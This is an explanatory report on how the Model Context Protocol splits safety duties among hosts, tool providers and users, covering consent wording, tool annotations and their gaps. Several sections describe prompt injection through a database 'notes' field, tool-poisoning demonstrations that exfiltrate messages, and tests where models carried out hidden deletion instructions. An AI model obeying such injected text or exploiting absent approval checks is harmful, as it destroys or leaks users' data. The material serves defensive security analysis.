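# Inconsistent safety policies for one AI tool across different host applications

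## How AI tools, host applications and their shared protocol fit together

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and call external tools. A tool is a function that a language model can request, such as reading a file, searching a database or deleting a customer's record. A programmer can write a tool once, and people can use it from ChatGPT, Claude Desktop, Cursor and many other applications. The standard cannot make those applications apply the same safety checks. One may ask the user to confirm a deletion, another may only show a warning, and a third may run the deletion immediately.

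### Why a model needs tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its knowledge is limited to its training data, and it can consider only as much text at one time as fits in its context window. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) gives these limits as the reason for connecting models to databases, search engines and web services. A model without tools can explain how to cancel a booking but cannot cancel it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Rafael Granados describes the user as the hands of such a model, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email while the model guesses at the state of systems it cannot see.

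Before MCP, developers who gave models tools had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, call this the M×N integration problem. Ten applications and twenty services need up to 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, so the same set needs 30 implementations. Plugin systems such as OpenAI's, which came between custom connectors and MCP, standardised how developers defined a tool but tied the tool to one company's models.

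A team that wrote its own calendar connector could decide both what the connector did and when the application should ask the user first. MCP saves teams from writing their own connectors, but it divides these decisions between people who may never have been in touch.

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which released it in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for fragmented integrations. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded together, but the protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction. At the time, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, the ready-made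 code for building hosts and servers. By July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main kits. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so downloads are only a loose measure of use, but use has grown as well. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August.

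### Hosts, servers and the people behind them

The host is the AI application a person uses. It holds the conversation, passes text to the model and shows the answer. The server is the program that offers tools to hosts, and the tool provider is the person or organisation that writes or operates it. The host creates and manages connectors, each of which handles the traffic with one server. The protocol's documents call these connectors "clients".

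A tool provider does not always own the service its tool reaches. Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, which belong to other companies. The maker of a host also does not always train the model inside it. A single tool call can therefore depend on a host's maker, a model developer, a tool provider and the owner of the underlying service, as well as the user.

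Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as its first principle that servers should be extremely easy to build, and leaves the complicated coordination to hosts. The host controls which servers connect, enforces security policies and consent requirements, and handles the user's authorisation decisions. This division of work makes it easy to publish a tool, but it also makes much of the tool's safety depend on software its provider did not write.

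Suppose the office manager of a small firm keeps its customer records in an online database, and a tool provider offers a server for that database with two tools. `list_records` reads records without changing them, and `delete_record` permanently removes a record. The manager connects the server to several hosts: a chat application for everyday questions, a desktop assistant for paperwork and a code editor for maintaining the firm's website. The server runs the same code for every host, and the manager gives the instructions in all of them.

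### The path of one tool call

The manager asks one of the hosts to remove a customer who appears twice.

The host first asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a list. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts (for `delete_record`, a record number). The provider may also attach tool annotations, which are labels describing how a tool behaves. The host then passes the descriptions to the model along with the conversation. The model does not normally see the tool's code, so it relies on the provider's description of what `delete_record` does.

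To find the duplicate, the model first needs the records, so it produces a call, a short structured message that names `list_records` and supplies the inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can choose a tool by itself based on the context and the user's request. But the model cannot contact the server directly, so its call has no effect until the host acts on it. The host can send the call, hold it until the user decides, or drop it.

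If the host sends the call, the server runs the function and returns the matching records, which the host adds to the model's context. The model finds the duplicate and produces a second call from the manager's one-sentence request. This call, to `delete_record`, would remove data, whereas the first only read it. The host again either sends the call or doesn't. If it does, the server deletes the record and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the manager that the job is done.

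A safety check could sit at any of the following points.

| Point on the path | Check that could sit there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the server | Review before a directory lists the server; the decision to connect it | The host's maker; the user |
| Listing the tools | The server leaves `delete_record` off the list for an account with read-only access | The tool provider |
| Passing descriptions to the model | The host hides a tool or screens its description | The host's maker, and the user where the host offers a switch |
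| Requesting the call | The model declines, or asks the user first | The model's developer |
| Sending the call | The host shows an approval prompt, consults an allowed list or blocks the call | The host's maker, and the user or employer within the settings it offers |
| Running the function | The server validates the inputs and checks the account's rights | The tool provider |
| Changing the data | The database or operating system refuses the action | Whoever administers the account or computer |
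| Returning the result | The server cleans its output; the host screens the result before the model reads it | The tool provider; the host's maker |

An approval prompt is a message that stops a call until the user allows or refuses it. An allowed list is a setting that specifies in advance which servers or tools may run without asking the user. Both apply when the host is about to send the call, which is the last point at which it can prevent the deletion. Gaire and colleagues call the host the policy enforcement point for this reason, and they cite research that treats human approval there as the primary, and often the only, line of defence.

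By design, the server does not receive the whole conversation and cannot inspect other servers. A call to `delete_record` includes the record number, the protocol version and some information about the host's identity and capabilities. None of these required details shows whether a person approved the call, so a provider who expects hosts to request approval before every deletion cannot tell from an ordinary call whether the host did so.

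The provider has one way to check with the user. Instead of completing a call, the server can return a request for further input, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the Model Context Protocol release announcement, expects to use this feature to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Because the request goes through the host, the feature works as a check on deletion only if the host supports it and puts the question to a person.

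### Local and remote servers

Where a server runs determines whose permissions it uses, and so how much damage a bad call can do.

A local server is a program on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses a file server for Claude Desktop as its example. The user puts a startup command and the folders the server may use in a settings file, and Claude Desktop starts the server whenever the application launches. The server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so "it can perform any file operations you can perform manually." The server program receives the folder list as an input, and a malicious server could ignore it unless the operating system or some other barrier prevented that. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises hosts to run local servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted access to files and the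 network. A local server can also act beyond the machine if the user gives it a key to an online service.

A remote server runs on the provider's machines or on rented ones, and hosts reach it over the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a remote server typically serves many connections, while a local one typically serves a single connection. A remote server can usually reach an online account, but it has no automatic right to read the user's files. The user signs in and grants access to the account, and the host receives a token, a digital pass that it attaches to its requests. Each token carries scopes, which define what its holder may do. The protocol's security guide forbids servers to accept tokens issued for another service and advises starting with a small set of low-risk scopes.

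Users often grant tools far more access than a task needs. The US National Security Agency, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), cites the server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which could include reading and writing in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material somewhere public. The agency adds that authorisation is optional in MCP, so some servers have no authorisation scheme.

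The records server in the example is remote. If the manager signs in with full rights from every host, `delete_record` can delete any record the manager could delete by hand. If one host has a read-only token and the server checks it properly, deletions from that host fail, no matter how permissive the host is.

### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

So far the manager has wanted the deletion. The harder cases are those in which nobody at the firm asked for it.

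A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as text in one context. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read. In the example, the attacker might be a customer who fills in the "notes" field of a web form. The text has no effect until the manager asks a routine question and `list_records` returns it. The model may then follow the text and request a deletion. This can happen even when the tool provider is honest and neither tool has a bug in the usual sense.

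Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata. The attacker is usually the tool provider or someone who has taken over the provider's server. The host passes this metadata to the model with the list of tools, so a poisoned tool can influence the model before anyone calls it. Checking the tool's inputs when it runs is too late to prevent this.

A poisoned description can also cause a host to misuse a different, legitimate tool. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a host that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description was harmless at installation, but after its second use the server replaced it with one that steered the host into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user noticing or approving. The protocol keeps servers from looking into one another, but this did not prevent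 the attack because the model read the descriptions from both. For the office manager, `delete_record` may therefore be only as safe as the least trustworthy server on the same host.

Even without an attacker, a model can misread the records and choose the wrong customer, and its call will look exactly like a correct one. A check just before the deletion therefore has to handle mistakes as well as attacks.

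### One tool, different outcomes

Two open-source hosts that Majeed and colleagues examined treat tool calls very differently. NextChat runs the tool the model requests and logs the call, without asking anyone for approval. ChatMCP opens a dialog before the tool runs, and the user must either allow the call or cancel it. If the manager connected the records server to both hosts, an injected request to delete a record would run in NextChat but wait for the manager's answer in ChatMCP. The manager might still click "allow", but the dialog gives them a chance to stop the deletion.

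The provider of the records server could publish identical code to both hosts and never learn that they handle it differently. Its staff might reasonably assume that any host would ask before an action as drastic as a deletion. The maker of a permissive host might assume that providers build safeguards into dangerous tools, or that users connect only servers they have looked into. The manager, seeing no warning, might assume that somebody had checked. Gaire and colleagues report that many vendors leave the hardening of MCP systems to integrators or end users. A responsibility gap arises when each party expects another to perform a safety check and nobody does. The remaining questions are why the safety of `delete_record` differs between hosts when its code is the same, and which of these parties can close the gap.

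## What the protocol asks of hosts, tool providers and users

MCP's maintainers set out each party's duties in a specification published in dated versions. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and in November the Model Context Protocol (2026) project scheduled the next one for 30 March 2027. A tool provider would look there to find out whether hosts will request confirmation before running `delete_record`, but the answer depends on which page the provider reads and whether the word "must" is capitalized.

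### Capital letters and binding duties

The Model Context Protocol specification follows BCP 14, a convention from internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so software that ignores one does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks a free choice. The draft of the specification's opening page gives the words these meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". A lower-case "must" expresses what the maintainers want, but a host can ignore it and still conform.

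The same page states the consent rule most plainly: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." That "must" is in lower case, however, and the Model Context Protocol page that defines tools uses capitalised but weaker wording, that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. The maker of a host could therefore decide, for a considered reason, to run tools without asking and still claim to follow the standard. A provider who had read only the opening page would expect every host to ask first.

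### Who has to do what

The table lists the main duties from these two pages, as well as from the specification's overview, its page on questions from servers and the companion security guide. The table uses "host" where the sources often use "client" or "application". In practice, duties that the sources assign to servers fall on the tool providers who write those servers.

| Duty | Party named | Strength of wording |
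|---|---|---|
| Obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool | Host | lower-case "must" |
| Show confirmation prompts for operations | Host | SHOULD |
| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Host | SHOULD |
| Obtain consent before exposing user data to a server | Host | lower-case "must" |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | Host | SHOULD |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Host | MUST |
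| Check results before the model reads them | Host | SHOULD |
| Log tool use for audit | Host | SHOULD |
| When a server asks the user something, show which server is asking and offer ways to decline and cancel | Host | MUST |
| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click local installation | Host | MUST, in the companion guide |
| Validate all tool inputs | Tool provider | MUST |
| Implement proper access controls | Tool provider | MUST |
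| Limit the rate of calls | Tool provider | MUST |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Tool provider | MUST |
| Follow the protocol's authorisation framework when connecting over HTTP | Host and tool provider | SHOULD |
| Consent to and understand all data access and operations | User | lower-case "must" |
| Understand what a tool does before authorising it | User | lower-case "should" |

Providers have binding duties around the tool call itself, while hosts mostly have recommendations. None of the four provider duties on the tools page requires asking the user anything. The user's duties are demanding as written, since they include understanding every operation a tool performs, which few people could claim to do. A software standard also cannot bind the person using the software.

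The pages also differ on which actions need consent. The opening page covers "any tool", while the tools page recommends prompts for "operations" in one place and "sensitive operations" in another, without defining "sensitive". `delete_record` is clearly sensitive. `list_records` changes nothing but exposes customers' details, so careful developers could disagree about whether it is sensitive. The wording also leaves open whether the user must consent to each call or whether an allowed-list entry made weeks earlier is enough. The tools page adds that the protocol does not require any specific way of interacting with the user.

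The provider's duties are worded more firmly, but a provider cannot meet all of them equally well. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) sorted MCP's main security risks by who can address them and how far anyone can trust the remedy. They first asked whether a programmer could write an automated test proving that a control works. Rejecting an expired token passes this test and gets high confidence. Server-side logging gets medium confidence, because it records the server's own activity reliably but misses an attack that runs across several servers. Sanitising outputs against prompt injection gets low confidence, because an attacker can always rephrase an instruction in words the filter does not recognise. When they tried the scheme on a file-transfer server built for companies, the high-confidence server controls worked and the low-confidence ones failed for reasons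 that no change to the server's code could fix. They studied only this one case, and did so as participants, but the result matches what is known about prompt injection. The provider of the records server is required to clean the text in the "notes" field, even though it has no reliable way to do so.

The protocol also requires access control but leaves the method largely open. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), software that connects over HTTP SHOULD follow the protocol's authorisation framework, local servers that communicate directly with the host SHOULD NOT, and the two sides may negotiate their own scheme. The NSA could therefore find servers with no authorisation scheme even though the standard demands "proper" access controls.

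The specification's tools page sets binding security requirements, marked by capitalised words, but terms like "proper" give a tester little to measure. This vagueness may explain why *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, wrongly states that the specification defines no normative (binding) security requirements.

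### Consent without a way to enforce it

The opening page states, directly after its principles, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Majeed and colleagues go further, writing that the standard specifies no approval mechanism for hosts to apply before a tool runs. This seems at first to contradict the sentence about obtaining consent before invoking any tool.

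Both statements can be true, because a duty is different from a mechanism for carrying it out. The opening page describes a result, the user's consent. A mechanism would be more definite, such as a message that hosts must send, a set format for the dialog or a test that a host can fail. MCP has such mechanisms for other matters. For example, every request must include the protocol version, and a server MUST reject a request without it and return a specified error code. The server can enforce this rule because it can detect a missing version, but it cannot detect a missing approval because an ordinary call carries no record of approval.

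A new "the user approved this" field would not solve the problem, because the host would fill it in itself. Host names already have this problem. Hosts SHOULD send their name and version with each request, but according to the overview page, nobody verifies these details. Servers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions or change their behaviour based on them. A provider who knows that NextChat runs calls without asking the user therefore has no dependable way to add an extra question for NextChat users alone.

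The specification's tools page recommends confirmation prompts but provides no mechanism for approval, so Majeed and colleagues' statement is correct only if it refers to mechanisms. Many hosts do not follow the recommendation. In their survey, only 37.2% of the open-source hosts they classified stop a call until the user approves it.

Capitalising the lower-case "must" would not make it enforceable, because a server cannot observe whether a host complies. The same is true of the capitalised duty hosts already have to distrust annotations from untrusted servers. But a capitalised duty to ask the user would give customers, reviewers and people reporting flaws a clear rule to hold a host to. At present the host's maker can reply that the specification only recommends asking.

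In November 2026, MCP's maintainers published an experimental design for sending files through the protocol, in which the host gets the user's approval before a file is sent. If no user is present, the decision follows "agent policy", meaning rules set beforehand. MCP's tools page still recommends that there always be a human who can say no.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The largest change in the July revision is the removal of sessions. Under earlier versions, a host and a server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could retain the information it received. Now a server MUST NOT rely on earlier requests to work out who is calling or what the host supports.

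Providers now have more work to do when a server needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server issues an identifier, which the model passes back later. Someone who guessed or stole the identifier could reach another customer's basket. The Model Context Protocol security guide therefore forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity, and recommends tying each one to the signed-in user. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, which is a fair description of the change to session handling.

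The revision also introduced the current way for a server to ask the user a question during a call, in which the host repeats the call with the answer attached. The server may not remember the first attempt, so it can give the host a block of data to send back with the answer. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), the server must protect that data against tampering if it affects authorisation or the work the tool does, but the protocol only recommends tying the data to a particular person, an expiry time and the original request. If a provider doesn't tie the data to the original request, the manager's "yes" to deleting one record could also work for another.

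The new binding duties for hosts mostly concern signing in. The Model Context Protocol list of changes requires a host to check which authorisation server a sign-in response came from, if the response names one, before exchanging it for a token. The host must also not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. These rules protect the account from a mix-up between services, but they don't stop a correctly signed-in host from sending an unwanted deletion request.

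The specification's list of changes has no entry on consent before a tool call. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol tools page had the same sentence about a human in the loop and the same three recommendations under it. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the specification also does not require hosts to ask for consent again when a provider rewrites a tool's definition. A server can notify the host of the change, but the user's earlier consent may carry over to a tool that now behaves differently.

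Elsewhere, the protocol has become stricter about what hosts display. The June 2025 version only recommended that hosts show which server was asking a question and let the user decline (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current version makes both a MUST (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host that supports such questions must therefore let the user refuse when a server asks about a deletion, but it may run the deletion without telling the user if the server does not ask.

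### SEP-1024 and the installation of local servers

The strictest consent rule for hosts applies before there are any tools to call. Delimarsky (2025) proposed it in July 2025 in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. The proposal is SEP-1024 in the series of proposed changes to MCP, and its status is Final.

It deals with "one-click" installation, where some hosts let a user add a local server by clicking a link that contains the server's settings, including the command that starts it. A host could run that command without showing it to the user, so an attacker could hide a harmful command in a link, post the link in a code repository, documentation page or social media thread, and wait for someone to click. Visual Studio Code and Cursor, two code editors that act as hosts, already had consent dialogs, but the specification did not require them. Delimarsky was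 concerned that other developers would build unsafe installers without realising it.

Under SEP-1024, a host that offers one-click installation MUST display the exact command in full, including all its arguments, and warn that running it may be dangerous. The host must not go ahead with the installation until the user approves it by a deliberate action, such as clicking a button, and it must let the user cancel. The rule doesn't change the messages between hosts and servers, so servers already installed keep working.

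The protocol's security guide, a companion to the specification, now includes similar duties, also with a capitalised MUST. It also adds recommendations, such as highlighting suspicious commands. Who must secure the launch of a local server is still in dispute. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol changelog records an update to the guide but does not mention SEP-1024 by number, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss the rule.

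Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command, that attackers may disguise one and that hosts may build the dialog badly. The rule covers only the command that starts a local server, not the server's later tool calls. The office manager's records server is remote, so SEP-1024 does not apply to it.

### OpenAI's advice to tool providers

OpenAI makes two hosts, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. *Build an MCP server*, its guide for people who write servers for them, explains that annotations help these hosts choose when to ask for confirmation but "do not replace authorization, validation, or confirmation in your server." The guide also tells providers to require confirmation for write actions that change something important. The MCP tools page does not give servers this duty.

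However, OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide also tells providers to "use the host's confirmation prompts for destructive actions", and a few paragraphs later to require human confirmation for irreversible operations. The sensible reading is that both the host and the provider should check, especially since the guide tells providers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. But a provider in a hurry could take the line about the host's prompts as permission to leave confirmation to ChatGPT.

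The advice is also vague about how a server should confirm an action. OpenAI's build guide describes asking the user questions to collect missing information, but does not mention asking them to confirm a deletion. A provider could instead split the tool in two, with one call to preview the deletion and another to carry it out, but a model can make both calls without involving a person. The security guide also suggests reviewing tool descriptions to discourage misuse, with "Do not use to delete records" as an example. Such a line may influence the model, but it cannot stop a call. Krakauer and Schaad point out that nothing guarantees a model will obey a control written in ordinary language.

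The provider and the host can each leave the check to the other. Suppose the provider of the records server follows the MCP specification by validating record numbers, checking the account's rights, limiting the rate of calls and cleaning the output as well as it can. The provider has read that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool, so it doesn't ask for confirmation itself. The maker of one of the manager's hosts has read OpenAI's advice and believes that responsible providers confirm consequential writes in their servers. Since the specification only recommends prompts, and users complain about them, this host runs the tools on a connected server without asking.

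A hidden instruction in a customer's note then leads the model to request a deletion. The record exists, the manager's account has the right to delete it, and one call is well within the limit, so the server deletes the record. The provider relied on a lower-case "must", and the host's maker relied on advice that OpenAI wrote for other people and that doesn't exempt any host from asking the user first. Neither broke a capitalised MUST by omitting that step.

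The provider could have guarded against this by making `delete_record` require an answer from the user, provided the host showed the question to a person. Hosts declare in each request whether they support such questions, and a server MUST return an error if it needs a capability the host has not declared. Deletions would then fail on hosts that don't support these questions, which would annoy some customers.

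## How a tool describes its own risks to a host

A tool provider that does not want to question the user directly can at least warn the host about its dangerous tools through tool annotations, which MCP added in its March 2025 revision. Besides a display title, there are four annotations, each a yes-or-no value.

### The four annotations and their defaults

| Annotation | Question the provider answers | Value if left out | `list_records` | `delete_record` |
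|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | true | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, can it delete or overwrite, as opposed to only adding? | true | not applicable | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the host repeat the same call without any further effect? | false | not applicable | true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities, such as websites? | true | debatable | false |

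The values for `delete_record` follow the documentation of Nuxt, a web framework, which gives the same values to a tool that deletes user accounts. Nuxt marks that tool as idempotent because deleting an account a second time has no additional effect.

`openWorldHint` is harder to set. In a March 2026 review of annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers call it the hint most sensitive to where a server runs, since "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine. The firm's database is a closed set of records, so the provider could reasonably choose `false` for `list_records`. But strangers can write in the "notes" field, so a host that took `false` to mean the output was safe to read would be wrong.

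All four defaults are cautious. A host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. If the provider labels neither tool, a host that follows the defaults must treat a harmless lookup like a deletion.

Tools that combine several actions have a similar problem. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy gives the example of a file tool that can both read and delete. Its label has to cover the worst case, so the tool looks dangerous even when the model is only using it to read. gyorgy recommends a separate tool for each action, which is how the records server is built.

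### Hint or contract

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, raised the main objection while annotations were still a proposal. He wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked how a host would use a flag that it could not trust. In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title.

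The cautious defaults make this objection stronger. If a host follows them, a label can only loosen the host's checks. An unlabelled `delete_record` already counts as destructive, so setting `destructiveHint` to true adds nothing. If `readOnlyHint` is set to true, however, the host may skip the approval prompt, which is what a malicious provider would want. A warning label from an unknown provider helps only with hosts that ignore the defaults and let unlabelled tools run.

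As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required hosts to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and left each host to decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of the official development kits, is stricter and says that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

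The host must still decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers' review, most hosts trust a server once someone installs it. Such a host would accept a malicious server's labels as soon as someone installed the server.

Even if the provider labels both of its tools correctly, three hosts can treat them differently and all claim to follow the specification. A host that trusts installed servers can run `list_records` immediately and ask before running `delete_record`. A stricter host, which has no separate reason to trust this provider, asks before running either. A host that never reads annotations may run both without asking.

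The review proposes testing whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. The maintainers consider a label a contract if it is valuable only when true, and a contract belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. `readOnlyHint` does poorly on this test because it is mostly useful for skipping a prompt, which is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers accept that a host cannot act on a read-only label from an untrusted server.

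Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives an example closer to a contract. Its sample access rule refuses any call to a tool whose read-only attribute is not true, and it treats a missing attribute as false. A model's output cannot override this rule, but the rule depends on the attribute being accurate.

### Missing labels

A label can fail the office manager because it is missing or false, or because the host ignores it. Researchers have measured missing labels most thoroughly, but their figures depend heavily on which servers they chose.

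Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted the remote servers in MCP's official registry and collected 98,291 tools from the 4,838 servers that returned any. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations. However, a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools, each with all four annotations set. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one annotation falls to 52.8%.

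Local servers annotate their tools somewhat less often. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random and tried to start each one once. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% for a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers are likely to overstate how common annotations are. Providers also tend to annotate all their tools or none, with 72 servers in the first group, 122 in the second and no server in between. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a much smaller share of annotated tools, 325 of 1,856, or about 18%.

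Even in MCP's own example server, only one of the 18 tools had annotations until May 2026, when the project accepted a change by the contributor olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

These counts include many harmless tools, for which a missing label matters less. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimated from the code of 1,000 repositories in the registry that 70% of such tools have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step. The 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, because their automated filter missed most of the destructive tools and they had to extrapolate from 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full. They classed 319 of the 1,519 tools in those repositories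 (21%) as destructive, whereas Trofimov and Novikov found that providers declare only 3.1% of tools destructive. The two studies used different samples and definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many dangerous tools have no warning label.

On a host that follows the defaults, a missing label leads to extra prompts but doesn't remove protection. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if 25 popular open-source applications all prompted for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired each application with each destructive tool in their sample. At present, the tool would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs, and under the stricter rule this would fall to 5.4%. But users would also see far more needless prompts. For tools that the filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user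 is prompted would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Accurate labels on harmless tools would lower that share, so providers of safe tools have a reason to label them too.

### False labels

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose providers labelled them read-only or non-destructive and added no confirmation of their own. This is the closest available measurement of false labels. When Yao and colleagues included tools their filter had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

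Some of these labels may be defensible. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, while MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". Sending an email adds a message without deleting anything, so an honest provider could set `destructiveHint` to false. The researchers also used language models to classify the tools, and human checkers judged some of the actions reversible or harmless.

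Larger surveys cannot settle whether providers' declarations are true, because Trofimov and Novikov recorded the declarations but never called a tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) deals with the related problem of written descriptions that do not match a tool's code. It recommends that hosts check for consistency before offering a tool to the model, and that consistency become a condition of publication.

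A tool's risk labels can be wrong by accident. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a framework for scientific tools, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false by default. These values suit database queries, which is the reason given in the code. But they reverse the protocol's defaults, and if a developer adds a tool that deletes data and forgets to change the values, the host receives labels that wrongly mark the tool as safe. The host cannot distinguish these labels from ones a provider chose carefully.

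### Ignored labels

A correct label has no effect unless the host acts on it. Yao and colleagues traced the default path of a tool call through 41 open-source hosts and development kits, and in 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive made no difference. Some of the 39 prompted even for ordinary calls, and the rest did not prompt at all.

The researchers also tested this under attack. They gave the models a tool that could delete notes and was labelled destructive, then hid an instruction to delete a second note in the output of a harmless listing tool. They ran the test through four development kits with five inexpensive models. One model never attempted the hidden deletion. The other four attempted it 180 times and succeeded every time. The deletion tool was correctly labelled, but no part of the system used the label to stop the calls.

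A provider can fix a missing or false label by editing a few lines of code, but it has no way to stop a host from ignoring the label.

### Why risk depends on the other tools in a session

Each annotation covers one tool, but some attacks use several tools together. The software developer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If a model has all three, a prompt injection in the untrusted content can make it read the private data and send it out. The Model Context Protocol review cites a demonstration that combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

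`list_records` alone provides two of the three capabilities, because it returns customers' private details and a "notes" field that strangers can write in. Suppose the manager also connects a mail server with a tool called `send_email`, and a customer's note contains an instruction to email the whole customer list to an outside address. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions would let both calls through, because `list_records` is accurately labeled as read-only and `send_email` as non-destructive.

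The provider of the records server could not have prevented this with a better label, since it doesn't know which other servers the manager uses. The risk also differs between the manager's hosts. In a chat application that has no way to send data out, the same note could not get the list to the attacker. In a code editor that lets the model run any command on the computer, the attack could work without a mail server, because a command can send the data.

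`openWorldHint` could help a host notice that a session combines tools that read from a closed database with tools that communicate with the outside world. The review also quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested labels for whether a tool reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out. With these labels, a host could treat a session as tainted once untrusted text had entered it, then either block any action that might leak data or ask the user first. The protection would come from the host's stricter rules, and the model would remain just as easy to fool.

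### Proposals for richer labels

Several proposals would give hosts this kind of information. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to the data that tools return. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a server could label a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and attribute it to a source. The labels would stay with the data as it moves between tools, and a server could label individual items in a mixed result. For example, if the records server labeled customers' details as private, a host could refuse to pass them to `send_email`. WebMCP, a related interface for tools on web pages, already has a simpler label. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* lists a hint that a tool's output may contain untrusted content.

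SEP-1862, also by Morrow, addresses tools that combine several actions. Before a call, the host would send the server the exact inputs and receive labels for that call alone. A combined file tool could then be labeled read-only when it reads a file and destructive when it deletes one.

gyorgy supports both proposals but points out that neither changes whom the host has to believe. The server would still write the labels, and a server that lies in its list of tools can also lie about a particular call or a piece of data. The proposals would therefore help honest providers give more precise warnings, but they would not expose dishonest ones.

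Another objection is that a label is pointless unless hosts act on it. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, could not see how a host would behave differently after receiving the annotations in an early draft of what became SEP-1984, a broader set for governance and user interfaces. Demand for annotations is also divided. According to the maintainers' review, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more annotations than MCP has.

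The maintainers set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider the proposals together, because the danger often lies in how labels combine. Four were on its agenda when its charter appeared, all of them drafts. They were SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417, which concerns model preferences for tools. The group is also considering whether labels should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a larger vocabulary. It can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, names Morrow and Reichel as the group's leaders and lists participants from Microsoft, Cloudflare, GitHub and the retailer Nordstrom. The group had no meeting schedule at that time.

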